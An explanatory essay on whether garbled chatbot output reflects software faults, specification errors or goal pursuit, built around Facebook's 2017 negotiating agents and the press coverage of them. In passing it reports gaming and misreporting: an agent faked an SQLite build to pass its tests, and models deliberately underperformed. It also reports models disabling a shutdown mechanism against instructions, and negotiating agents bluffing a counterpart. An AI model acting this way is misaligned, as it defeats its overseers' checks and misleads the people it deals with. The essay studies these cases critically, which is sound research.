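# Whether garbled output from language models is misbehaviour or a specification error

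## How a language model produces text, and what counts as misbehaviour

A language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Their prose is usually fluent, but it sometimes goes wrong. A reply may turn into nonsense, Chinese characters may appear in the middle of an English sentence, the same word may turn up in answer after answer, or a model may write its working notes in a shorthand that looks private. Since 2017, when newspapers reported on a garbled transcript from Facebook's negotiating chatbots, people have often taken such episodes for machines acting on plans of their own.

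Garbled output may come from a fault in the software that runs the model, or the developers may never have asked for readable English where it is missing. To distinguish these explanations from a real plan by the model, we need to know something about how it produces text and use the word "misbehaviour" carefully.

### From probabilities to a sentence

Suppose a user asks when the museum opens and a chatbot replies, "The museum opens at nine." The model produced that reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the question and the words "The museum opens at", it computed the probability that each token in its vocabulary would come next. It might, for example, have given 0.70 to "nine", 0.25 to "ten" and 0.04 to "noon", with the remaining 0.01 spread over many thousands of other tokens, including Thai syllables and fragments of computer code.

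In the next step, sampling, software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again to get the next one. If the user repeats the question, the software may draw "ten". Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a common safeguard used for the company's Claude models, top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999. With a threshold of 0.99, "nine", "ten" and "noon" are enough to reach it, so no Thai syllable can follow "The museum opens at", however often the user asks.

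A language model first gets its probabilities by imitating human writing. Developers run it over a vast amount of text and adjust its weights, the numbers inside it, so that the token that came next gets a higher probability. After many pages in which "opens at" comes before an hour, the model gives hours a high probability after that phrase. This training does not check whether a particular museum opens at nine, and it does not give the model an outcome to bring about. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes language models before reinforcement learning as "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". Such a model moves from one state to the next without working to increase any quantity, and developers have to train it further before it acts like an optimiser.

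Reinforcement learning is one way to do that. The model writes many answers to a question, a person or a program gives each answer a score, called the reward, and training makes the tokens of high-scoring answers more likely. For the museum question, the scorer might be a short program that awards one point if the reply contains the right hour. "The museum opens at nine" and "nine nine museum nine" would both earn the point, so if the garbled string came up during training, training would strengthen it as much as the sentence. Answering in grammatical English is a language convention, a rule that people expect without stating it, and this reward does not enforce it.

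A program that picks one token at a time may still be steering towards something. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which models selected later parts of their output before producing the tokens in between.

### Where the output can go wrong

The museum sentence can fail at four points. The serving software may mishandle the probabilities and put a Thai greeting after "opens at", even though the greeting had almost no chance of being selected. The training data may include museum websites whose opening hours came through as scrambled characters, which a model that imitates the data faithfully will reproduce. The reward may not depend on grammar, as with the one-point scorer above. Finally, the operator may give the wrong instructions. An operator who tells the model to use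 as few words as possible may get "mus. 9" and have no grounds for complaint.

A *serving fault* is an error in the software or hardware that runs a trained model. It corrupts the output but doesn't change the model. A *specification error* is a gap between what developers wanted and what their reward, training data or instructions asked for. This is a broad use of "specification". *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses "task specification" to cover the choice of training environment as well as the reward. For language models, it makes sense to add the training text and written instructions, since developers also use those to express what they want.

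A model shows *goal-directed misbehaviour* when it steers towards an outcome that users or developers did not want, and changes its means when something blocks the way. "Nine nine museum nine" has no goal that a reader can identify. By contrast, a booking agent instructed to get a visitor into the museum by nine would show goal-directed misbehaviour if it found that the doors open at ten and broke into the museum's calendar to change the hour, even if every message it wrote was in perfect English.

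### Cause and steering are separate questions

"Serving fault" and "specification error" describe what caused an output, while "goal-directed misbehaviour" concerns whether the system is steering towards an outcome. A single episode can therefore involve both a specification error and goal-directed misbehaviour, a combination researchers have studied for years under the name "specification gaming".

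Krakovna and colleagues define specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the result its designers intended. In one of their examples, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. Krakovna and colleagues blame the misspecified reward, not a flaw in the learning algorithm. The arm was working properly when it reached this high-scoring state, even though nobody wanted that result.

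Current language models also game their specifications. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, in which a model could score highly by unintended means. Every model they tested exploited the loopholes at a non-negligible rate in most of the settings. Reinforcement learning for reasoning raised the rate substantially, and countermeasures applied when the model was in use lowered it but did not eliminate it. A specification error can therefore still be harmful, because the same sort of gap that lets gibberish through can also produce a system that is good at the wrong task.

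A system can also pursue the wrong goal when the specification is right. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the title term for cases where a model can still do the intended task in a new situation, but its behaviour fits a different goal instead, one that coincided with the intended goal during training. In their language-model example, they gave Gopher, a large DeepMind model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3, each with exactly two unknown values for the model to ask about. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before correctly answering 8. This behaviour fitted the goal of asking at least one question before answering, even though the prompt told the model to give the value once it knew all the variables.

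The Gopher case may partly be a specification error. The written instruction was correct, but none of the ten examples showed an expression without unknowns, and under the wide definition above that omission is a gap in the specification. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) allows for both failures occurring together, where developers state a goal imperfectly and the system then generalises it badly.

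Shah and colleagues distinguish goal misgeneralisation, where a model competently pursues the wrong goal in a new situation, from failures where it breaks or acts at random. They illustrate this with an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a companion that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralisation, and a reply that becomes incoherent looks much more like the first.

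The remedies differ as well. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans by predicting how its surroundings will respond. Better predictions should fix incompetence, but they can make the result worse if the system is planning towards the wrong goal.

Repetition offers some evidence about steering. Hägele and colleagues split a model's error into two components:

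*Error = Bias² + Variance*

Bias is a model's tendency towards one particular wrong answer, and variance is the scatter among its answers. Error-incoherence is variance's share of the total error. It is 0 when a model always errs in the same way and 1 when its errors are wholly inconsistent. A chatbot that gives the same wrong opening time for a museum in all thirty trials has only bias, while one that gives many different times has high variance. In tests on several advanced models of 2025, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions.

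Consistent errors in a model's language do not by themselves show that it is pursuing the wrong objective, although Hägele and colleagues treat bias as the mark of a system that consistently does so. A chatbot that inserts the same unneeded word into every answer errs consistently but may not be pursuing any outcome. Scatter in the errors is more informative, because a system that pursues an outcome and has the skill to reach it should reach it consistently.

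### Four tests for a strange output

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of unwanted goals, with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. It warns against the faults of that earlier work, including a readiness to see human traits in other agents and a heavy reliance on anecdote. A strange transcript is an anecdote until someone changes the conditions and observes the result. Four questions are the most useful for judging the cases from 2017 to 2026, but no single one is enough to settle a case, because nobody has direct access to the true reason for a model's action. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on investigating alarming behaviour, therefore uses agreement between independent experiments as its standard of evidence.

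If garbled output disappears when the same model runs on other machines or software, the likely cause is a serving fault. In August 2025, some of Anthropic's models began putting Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English prompts on the company's own service, while the same models on third-party platforms did not. That pattern suggests the cause was not in the weights, and so was not something the models had learned. The comparison needs the same instructions and settings on both sides, and many repetitions, because sampling is random and faults can be intermittent. Anthropic found that with one of its bugs, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. If the output persists everywhere, the cause lies in training or the prompt, and it could be either a specification error or goal-directed misbehaviour.

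If nothing in the reward or the instructions ruled the output out, a specification error is the natural diagnosis. The lack of a rule is little evidence of whether the model was steering toward the output, since nothing in the Lego reward forbade flipping the block. Outsiders also rarely see a company's reward or its full instructions, so they have to rely on the company's own account of them.

Even when a model produces output that a rule forbids, which looks more serious, it may have had conflicting instructions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, collects ten alarming behaviours for which investigators found benign explanations. In one, models working on maths problems disabled a shutdown mechanism despite an instruction to allow shutdown. The behaviour disappeared once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the maths.

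Such explanations can be overstated. *Why did my model do that?* attributes deliberate underperformance by DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3 almost entirely to confusion about what the user wanted. A commenter objected that confusion did not fully account for the behaviour, and that more thorough experiments on o3 already existed, which also examined the model's sensitivity to consequences.

To test whether a model uses its odd text, researchers can delete the text, replace it with plain English, or have the model rewrite the passage, and then measure how often the model still gets the right answer. If success falls, that suggests the model was using the text, much as a person uses abbreviations in notes. It doesn't show that the text had a hidden purpose, because ordinary English notes are useful too. The fall could also come from the disruption of cutting any text, so researchers can remove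 a similar amount of ordinary text as a control. If success holds steady, the odd text was probably a by-product, though the model may have compensated elsewhere.

Tools that read a model's internal activity cannot yet replace this sort of experiment. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) explained unexpected behaviour by editing prompts and recording what changed. AI agents equipped with tools for reading internal activity predicted the results no better than agents that had only read the transcript.

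**Does the system reach the same outcome by other means when blocked?** This question bears most directly on steering. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a simple filter on destructive commands should stop a model that deleted its monitoring code out of confusion, whereas a model set on subverting its overseers would get round the filter. *SysAdmin* (2026) describes a small case of a model steering towards a passed test by other means. GPT-5 Mini could not compile the database program SQLite as its task required, so it read the test file, built a fake program that returned the expected outputs, and added dummy files to satisfy the remaining checks. Garbled text has no obvious counterpart to this. If someone alleges that the text is a secret code, the relevant evidence is whether the message gets through by another route once the code is unavailable.

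Taking a detour does not prove that a system has a goal. Arghal and colleagues placed an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, in a grid where a locked door stood between it and its destination, and it fetched the key and got through in every run. When they removed the door, so that the key was useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were towards the key. Some of the apparent planning may therefore have been a tendency to move towards keys. Arghal and colleagues also note that a system that never gets past the obstacle may have the goal but lack the ability to reach it.

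Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and hold that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. On their view, calling a system goal-directed reports how well a formal description fits it. The blocking test is compatible with this view, because Shah and colleagues' definition requires neither a "desire" nor a goal stored inside the model, only behaviour that amounts to doing some task well. If describing a system as trying to make a test pass correctly predicts what it will do when it next meets an obstacle, its developers have a practical reason to guard against that aim, whatever they believe about its inner life. The same persistence makes an agent useful when the user asked for the outcome.

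## Facebook's negotiating chatbots, 2017

The garbled transcript of 2017 came from an experiment at Facebook's AI laboratory, where researchers wanted a chatbot that could negotiate with people in ordinary English. *Deal or No Deal* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) explains how they built one. It mentions in passing that another version of the training led the chatbots away from human language. It also describes a bargaining tactic, conducted in good English, that looks much more like the pursuit of a goal than the garble does.

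### Books, hats and balls

In the game, two players see the same five to seven items, a mixture of books, hats and balls, and have to divide them. Each player has privately assigned values that add up to 10 points across all the items, so one might value a book at 6 points and the other at 3. They send each other messages until one of them declares a deal, and then each separately records who gets what. If the records match, each player scores the value of the items they received; otherwise both score zero. They also score zero if they give up without a deal, which the rules allow after ten turns.

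Lewis and colleagues first collected 5,808 dialogues by paying workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to play against each other. They trained a small neural network to imitate these dialogues by predicting each word from the words before it and the player's own values. The resulting agent wrote fluent English but negotiated poorly and gave way too easily.

Facebook's researchers trained the chatbot further with reinforcement learning to make it bargain harder. The chatbot negotiated with a partner in 4,086 simulated conversations, and its reward was its own score in the game. Like the museum scorer that accepted "nine nine museum nine", this reward did not depend on grammar.

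### How one good deal rewards every word

A negotiation produces a single score, which the training program has to turn into a judgement on many separate words. Lewis and colleagues gave a share of the result to every word the agent had written. For the word at position *t* in a dialogue of *T* words, the share is

*R = γ^(T − t) × (r − μ)*

Here *r* is the agent's score in that game and *μ* is the running average of its scores, so *R* is positive when the agent scores above its average and negative when it scores below. The discount factor *γ*, which Lewis and colleagues set at 0.95, gives more weight to words near the end of the dialogue. (They write the formula as a sum over all the agent's words.) Training then makes words with a positive *R* more likely and words with a negative *R* less likely.

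Suppose a dialogue is 15 words long, and words 6 to 10 are the agent's message "i i want the hats", in which the second "i" is a mistake. The agent gets a deal worth 9 points against an average of 5, so *r − μ* is 4. The first "i" then receives a credit of 0.95⁹ × 4, or 2.52. The second "i" receives 2.65, "want" 2.79, "the" 2.94 and "hats" 3.10. Every figure is positive, so training makes the whole message more likely, including the extra "i". The extra "i" gets slightly more credit than the correct one because it comes later.

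After a deal worth only 2 points, *r − μ* would be −3, and the same update would make the stray "i" less likely. If the extra word has no effect on the deals, these changes cancel out on average over a very large number of games. They may not cancel over a few thousand, so a few lucky deals early in training can lead the model to use the extra word regularly.

### What happened when both agents learned

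The partner in the simulated conversations was the imitation agent with its weights frozen, so it did not learn during the training. Lewis and colleagues froze the weights because when they had updated both agents, the pair diverged from human language. In its announcement of the research, Facebook said more colourfully that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating".

A second learner would matter because it can adapt to the agent's messages, whereas a frozen partner has only learned to respond to English. If the agent sends a frozen partner gibberish, the partner is likely to record a different deal, and both score zero. But suppose the agent happens to write "i i i" to a partner that is still learning, before a few deals in which the agent gets three items. The partner can learn to give up three items whenever "i i i" appears. The phrase then starts to work, and the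 reward strengthens it on both sides. The messages only have to work between the two agents. Slashdot's *Facebook's AI Keeps Inventing Languages That Humans Can't Understand* quotes Dhruv Batra, who co-wrote the paper, telling Fast Company that there "was no reward to sticking to English language".

Researchers call this movement away from human language *language drift*. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) describes it as a general hazard for agents trained first on human text and then only for success at a task. Such agents slowly lose the grammar and word meanings they started with. Facebook trained its chatbots in these two stages, so the drift was not peculiar to them.

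The famous transcript appeared in The Atlantic in June 2017, in an article that Nextgov republished as *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017). It shows two agents labelled Alice and Bob. Alice's first line begins "balls have zero to me" and repeats "to me" until it breaks off. Bob's lines are variations on "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops.

Neither Lewis and colleagues nor Facebook's announcement printed these lines, and The Atlantic did not name the training run that produced them. Linking them to the run in which both agents learned is therefore an inference, though a strong one. Lewis and colleagues and Facebook both say that version of the training was abandoned because the agents' language diverged from human language. eWeek's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry* also places the garble in the part of the research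 where the agents practised on each other. The agents from the final version negotiated with people on Mechanical Turk, few of whom seemed to realise that they were dealing with a machine, as they would have if the agents had written like Alice.

The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017) blamed the nonsense on a software bug that Facebook had found and fixed. Lewis and colleagues describe no bug. On their account, the training worked as they had set it up, but they had rewarded only good deals when they wanted good deals in English, which makes the nonsense a specification error rather than a software fault.

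### Two repairs, and the price of good English

Lewis and colleagues made two changes to keep the agents speaking English. They froze the partner, as described above, and after every four reinforcement learning updates they made one update on the human dialogues, using the original imitation training. They did not report a run with only one of these changes, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

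The June 2017 paper described both changes. That month, the World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017) reported to general readers that the researchers had adjusted their model because of the drift. The headlines about Facebook shutting down its chatbots appeared about six weeks later.

Developers can also put English into the reward itself, by subtracting a penalty for departing from human language:

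*Total = expected points − weight × departure*

The departure can be measured by how improbable a message is under a model of human writing. The figures in this table are invented and show how the weight changes which message wins.

| Message | Expected points | Departure | Total at weight 0 | Total at weight 0.1 | Total at weight 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "i i can i i i everything else" | 8 | 30 | 8.0 | 5.0 | −7.0 |
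| "I'll take three balls, you have the rest" | 7 | 8 | 7.0 | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| "ok deal" | 5 | 2 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

With no penalty, the garbled message wins by a point. A weight of 0.1 is enough to put the plain English offer ahead. At 0.5 the best choice is "ok deal", which is excellent English but poor bargaining. The penalty lowers the garbled message's score without ruling it out, so if that message earned 10 points instead of 8, it would win again at a weight of 0.1, by 7.0 to 6.2.

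*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (2019) tested a version of this penalty in a translation game. Tuning on task reward alone produced flatter and more repetitive text. Adding a language model's score to the reward reduced the drift, but words stopped corresponding to their proper meanings. The agents also overused common grammatical words, which are easy for a language model to predict. A penalty on improbable wording can therefore preserve grammar without preserving meaning, and the experimenters later added constraints on meaning too.

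How much does good English cost? Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, approach this mathematically, for single models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They define a model's language drift as the average divergence between the distribution of human text and the distribution of the model's text:

*LD(π) = E[D_KL(P_human ‖ π)]*

Here *π* is the model, *E* is an average over prompts, and *D_KL*, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the model gives less probability to things that people would write. They prove that if the reward depends only on the final answer, a model can drift arbitrarily far while its reward rises or holds steady. Training on a fixed set of example texts limits the drift. This fits Facebook's experience, since the updates on human dialogues pushed the model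 towards human language in a way that the negotiation score did not.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model could reach. But drift in this sense need not make the model's English less readable. The best-scoring model in the proof puts all its probability on the most likely answer. People's answers vary, so the model's distribution counts as having drifted even if every sentence it writes is readable. Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems people usually get wrong, a model that reaches right answers through human-looking reasoning must be using the words in a new sense. They accept that their theorems do not establish how much drift practical training requires.

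Experiments have given mixed results on whether constraining a model's language lowers its performance. Sullivan and Koller cite DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model that mixed English and Chinese, as a case where a language penalty reduced performance somewhat. Lu and colleagues reduced drift and improved task success by periodically copying the agent, tuning the copy on the task and having the original imitate the copy's output. In their translation game, this did better on both measures than the methods they compared it with. Their result is consistent with the theorem, which concerns the highest possible reward, because an agent still well short of that maximum can improve its English and its score together.

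### How the repaired agents negotiated

Lewis and colleagues used perplexity to measure the drift that remained after their repairs. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between at each step, and a lower score on human dialogues means the model predicts human wording better. The imitation agent scored 5.47 on the test dialogues and the agent with reinforcement learning scored 5.86, about 7% higher. Lewis and colleagues gave no figure for the run in which both agents learned, so the size of the repairs' effect is unknown. They also noted that some of the remaining difference might reflect different bargaining choices rather than worse English.

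They also improved the agents with a planning method they called dialogue rollouts. Before sending a message, the agent drafts ten candidates, simulates the rest of the conversation five times for each, and sends the one with the best average score. The imitation agent and the reinforcement learning agent can each run with or without rollouts, which gives four agents to compare. In cells with two scores, the agent's average comes first and its opponent's second, with failed negotiations counted as zero.

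| Agent | Against the imitation agent | Against people | Negotiations with people that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

The strongest negotiator beat the imitation agent by 8.3 to 4.2 while writing in English, so garbled messages were evidently not necessary for a high score. This is some evidence that the earlier drift was a by-product of the set-up rather than a means to better deals.

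The strongest negotiator did less well against people, whom it outscored mainly by leaving both sides with less. When it reached a deal, it averaged 8.0 points to the person's 7.1. But it reached a deal in only 57.2% of negotiations, compared with 76.5% for the imitation agent, and over all its negotiations it averaged 4.6 points, slightly fewer than the imitation agent's 4.7.

Lewis and colleagues trace this to the simulated partner. The agents trained or planned for a high score tended to rephrase the same demand turn after turn. The imitation agent gave in to this, but people often took zero points rather than surrender to a stubborn opponent. So the same experiment had another specification error, the choice of a practice partner that gave in more easily than people do, and this one produced readable messages.

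The agent also often began a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that in the human dialogues such phrases usually came just before the end, when the other player had stopped haggling, so the agent predicted that using them would help get an offer accepted. If that is right, "I agree" had started to lose its meaning even though the agent's English was still grammatical. The supervised updates did not prevent this, and a penalty on improbable wording might not have either, because people are very likely to write "I agree".

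### The worthless books

The behaviour closest to goal pursuit is also in ordinary English. Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" of an agent showing interest in an item that was worth nothing to it, and later giving the item up as if making a concession.

In the paper's example, the strongest negotiating agent would get 5 points for each of the two hats and nothing for the four books or the ball. It first offered the ball in exchange for everything else. When the person refused, it said that it needed the hats and that the person could have the rest. The person agreed and scored 6 points, while the agent scored the full 10.

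Here the expected result helped decide what the agent wrote, since the planning method picks messages by their simulated final scores. The agent also changed its offer after a refusal and still got everything of value to it. That is a modest version of the blocking test. The garbled transcript has nothing like it, because Alice repeats much the same line whatever Bob writes.

Lewis and colleagues go further and say that their agents have "learnt to deceive". They have a reasonable argument for expecting this. People were generally honest in the dialogues the researchers collected, so an agent that imitates them should give a deceptive message a low probability, but an agent that plans ahead may still choose one if it leads to a high score. The researchers also set a demanding standard for deceit, describing it as a skill that requires forming a hypothesis about what the other party believes.

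The example does not meet that standard. The agent never makes a false statement about its values. Its first offer only implies that it wants the books, and its later claim to need the hats is true. The agent plans by predicting what will come next in the conversation, and nobody tested whether it also keeps track of what the other player believes. Asking for nearly everything and then retreating is also a common way to open a negotiation, and a player who did so with no intent to mislead would produce the same dialogue.

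One test is whether the imitation agent asks for worthless items just as often. If it does, neither the reward nor the planning explains the habit. Facebook called it a tactic "that people use regularly" in its announcement, so the agent may simply have picked it up from the human dialogues. Another test would be to pair the planning agent with a partner that ignores earlier demands, so that showing interest in the books brings no advantage, and see whether the tactic disappears. Lewis and colleagues give neither a count of the cases nor a comparison of this kind.

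*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play* (2024) later reported that when language models were trained on the same game by playing against themselves, their dialogues became less varied and they did not appear to learn high-level strategy or negotiation tactics. These were different models, so the result does not refute what Lewis and colleagues saw in 2017, but it suggests that practising for points will not reliably produce a cunning negotiator.

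"Bluff" is a safer word than "deceive" because it describes the move without implying that the agent had reasoned about the other player's beliefs. The bluff does fit the description of a system steering towards an outcome, but it is harder to call it misbehaviour, because the agents were rewarded for points and Facebook listed the tactic among their achievements. If the developers had wanted an honest negotiator, they would have needed to specify honesty, just as they had needed to specify English.

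### Was the garble a language?

Batra thought that the garbled messages could carry meaning. ISPR's *Negotiating chatbots fool users, invent language, raise fears of AI* (2017) reproduced his explanation that agents invent codewords, and that one might repeat "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (2026) applies the same idea to the transcript. It translates "i i can i i i everything else" as "I'll have three, and you have everything else", and describes the shorthand as efficient.

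The reading is plausible for Bob. He writes "i" between one and five times, and a count of items could vary in the same way. But Kahn's translation uses only the three that follow "can" and leaves the first two unexplained, and he cites no test of the reading. Alice's lines fit it badly. She repeats "to me" seven or eight times in every message, whatever Bob has just written, so the repetition can hardly be a running count of what she wants. It is also inefficient. The lines that begin "balls have zero" are about twenty words long, while the people in Facebook's dialogues averaged 7.6 words a turn, and the reward did not penalise the agents for extra words.

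In the Language Log post *balls have zero to me to me to me to me*, Mark Liberman, a linguist at the University of Pennsylvania, compared the transcript with the strings that Google Translate then produced when people typed nonsense into it. A translation program has no partner to bargain with, so a neural network can produce this kind of repetition without communicating anything. Liberman was willing to call the chatbots' system a language in the loose sense of "machine language". He doubted that it resembled a human language, but thought there was too little information to be sure.

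The best evidence that the agents communicated something is a Facebook spokesperson's remark to The Atlantic that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in a successful deal. A deal requires both agents to record the same split. Three balls, two hats and a book can be divided in 24 ways, so two agents choosing at random would match in only one game in 24 on average. But even frequent deals would not prove that the messages mattered. Both agents see the same items, so they could agree every time without using the messages by following a fixed habit, such as Alice always taking the balls. A better test would hold the items fixed, change one agent's private values, and check whether the messages and the final split also change.

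*Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura, Batra and colleagues, 2017) describes a related experiment, a cooperative guessing game with 64 objects, each a different combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent sees an object. The other has to find out two of its features, such as colour and shape, by exchanging symbols with the first over two rounds, and both receive the same reward. Unlike Facebook's agents, these started with no human language and had no conflicting interests.

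With a vocabulary of 64 symbols each, the agents achieved near-perfect results in training. But the answering agent mostly ignored the questions. It used a pair of symbols to stand for a whole object. For example, "14, 31" and "40, 1" both meant a filled red triangle. No symbol stood for red by itself. The agents succeeded only 25.6% of the time on objects that had not come up in training, because they had no code for a new combination of familiar features.

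Cutting the vocabulary to 3 symbols for questions and 12 for answers did not make the code much more like a language, because the meaning of an answer in the second round still depended on the answer in the first. Kottur and colleagues then reduced the answers to 4 symbols and erased the answering agent's memory between rounds. This gave the symbols stable meanings. One question symbol asked for the colour, and the answer "1" to that question always meant blue. The agents could then combine known symbols, as speakers of human languages can, to describe an object they had never encountered.

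OpenAI's *Learning to communicate* describes similar codebooks. Agents with large vocabularies came to use a single word for an entire instruction, such as telling the red agent to go to the blue landmark. Like Facebook's researchers, OpenAI's changed the training objective. They added a reward for words already in frequent use, which discouraged the agents from coining a new one for every message.

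These results support Batra to the extent that strings without meaning to a human reader can carry exact information between two agents. They also show that agents can succeed at a task with only a list of arbitrary codes, so success is weak evidence of a language. The published transcript does not include the items, their values or the final deal, so we still don't know whether Alice and Bob had even a codebook. Lewis and colleagues released their code and dialogues, so anyone can test this by training both agents together and changing the number of times Bob writes "i".

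## How the press reported chatbots with a secret language

Facebook announced its negotiation research on 14 June 2017, and within days reporters were writing about the chatbots' strange language. At the end of July, new articles said that frightened engineers had shut the experiment down. These articles quoted the same transcript as the earlier ones and reported no new experiment. Much of the difference between the earlier and later coverage is in a few verbs, and enough of the articles survive to show roughly where the wording changed.

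### Awe before alarm

Adrienne LaFrance of The Atlantic wrote her article about the remark on language drift, which she called "a buried line" in Facebook's report. Poetry Foundation's *Machines Develop Non-Human Language* (2017) shared her article with poetry readers on 16 June. ArtsJournal's *Wow* quoted her suggestion that anyone who felt no "wonder and awe" should watch *Blade Runner*. Her tone was excited, but she described the researchers' response accurately. In her follow-up, which the Poetry Foundation excerpted on 21 June, she wrote that the researchers "had to tweak their model" to keep the conversation understandable, because they eventually wanted chatbots that could talk to people.

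Other June reports were calmer. The Next Web's *Facebook's AI accidentally created its own language* (2017) called the language "mostly gibberish" and said the chatbots were not "singularity-level beings". The Philippine Inquirer's *Facebook AI chatbots made up their own language by accident* (2017) did not mention a shutdown. Its boldest speculation was that such work might one day lead to quirky robots like Wall-E.

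The June articles already presented the chatbots' drift from human language as a discovery, whereas the research paper had given it as the reason for freezing one agent's weights. The Next Web also wrote that the chatbots had begun "to deviate from the scripted norms", but they had no script, only human dialogues to imitate.

### Fast Company and the word "stopped"

On 14 July, Fast Company's design site published an article by Mark Wilson, who had interviewed two of the researchers, Dhruv Batra and Mike Lewis. Wilson (2017), in *AI Is Inventing Languages Humans Can't Understand*, explained that the reward had never favoured English, and most later reports repeated this explanation. He also reported that Facebook "ultimately opted to require its negotiation bots to speak in plain old English" because, as Lewis told him, "Our interest was having bots who could talk to people."

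That was right, but Wilson told it as an incident. He wrote that the agents spoke English "at first", and "then researchers realized they'd made a mistake in programming". This presented a training variant that the researchers had tried and dropped as a mistake they had suddenly discovered. The full headline included the question "Should We Stop It?", and Wilson imagined software that could "gossip out of our earshot" while people had no idea what it was saying. He was asking about future machines, but a hurried reader could easily think the question was about Alice and Bob.

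Wilson made some smaller mistakes that help to trace the later coverage. He called the set-up a "generative adversarial network", a different technique in which one network produces imitations and another tries to tell them from real examples. He also misquoted Bob's line in the transcript, "i can i i everything else", as "I can can I I everything else". If a later article includes the second "can", its writer probably took the line from Wilson, directly or at second hand, without checking the transcript.

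Two days later Slashdot quoted the site's summary of the story, which said that the researchers had noticed their bots chattering in a new language and "Then they stopped it." Here "it" means the chattering, but it can just as easily be read as the AI, and two weeks later many outlets reported that the researchers had stopped the AI. The Slashdot summary also credited "one of the researchers" with a passage that the journalist, Wilson, had written in his own voice, about how adding conversations between AIs would make complex systems even harder to understand.

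### How "require English" became "pull the plug"

Meanwhile Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had publicly fallen out over AI. According to a timeline by BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, Musk called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation on 15 July, Zuckerberg described such talk as "pretty irresponsible" on 24 July, and Musk replied the next day that Zuckerberg's knowledge of the subject was limited. The BBC later suggested that this quarrel might have revived the chatbot story. The only evidence for this is that the timing fits and several of the articles mention the two men.

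The shutdown appears in an article from the news site Digital Journal, which survives in a blog's copy, *Researchers @ Facebook shut down AI that invented its own language* (2017). The article cites Fast Company, but while Wilson reported that Facebook required English, it says researchers "shut the system down when they realized the AI was no longer using English". That sentence omits Facebook's wish for chatbots that could talk to customers, so a reader has to guess why the loss of English would lead to a shutdown.

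Other writers supplied reasons for the shutdown. On 28 July EEJournal (2017), an electronics site, ran a short notice under almost the same headline, attributing the shutdown to "concerns we could lose control of AI". It is unclear whether EEJournal added this motive or took it from another version of Digital Journal's text. On the same day, IFLScience's *Facebook AIs Develop Their Own Language That No Human Can Understand* (2017) said Facebook had stopped the AI because it was doing its job too well.

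PC Gamer's *Facebook kills AI that invented its own language because English was slow* cited Digital Journal as its source. It said the AI had "grown fed up" with the nuances of English and that its phrases had "spooked the researchers". The article gave the true explanation several paragraphs below this false one, quoting Batra on the missing reward and reporting that Facebook wanted bots that could talk to people.

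BGR's *Facebook Engineers Panic, Pull Plug On AI* leaves out the true reason and says that Facebook's engineers "were forced to pull the plug" and "had no choice but to shut down the system". It quotes nobody to support its claim that they panicked. It quotes Bob with Wilson's extra "can", so at least some of its material goes back to the Fast Company article, which reports no panic. BGR also refers to "the events of this weekend", although Facebook had described the drift and its remedy in mid-June.

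BOOM traced the Indian coverage back through a separate chain of reports. A story from the news agency IANS cited a Tech Times report of 30 July, which linked to an Inquisitr story of 29 July. FactorDaily, an Indian technology site, wrote that Facebook shut the chatbots down "because things got out of hand" and that they had been "defying the codes provided".

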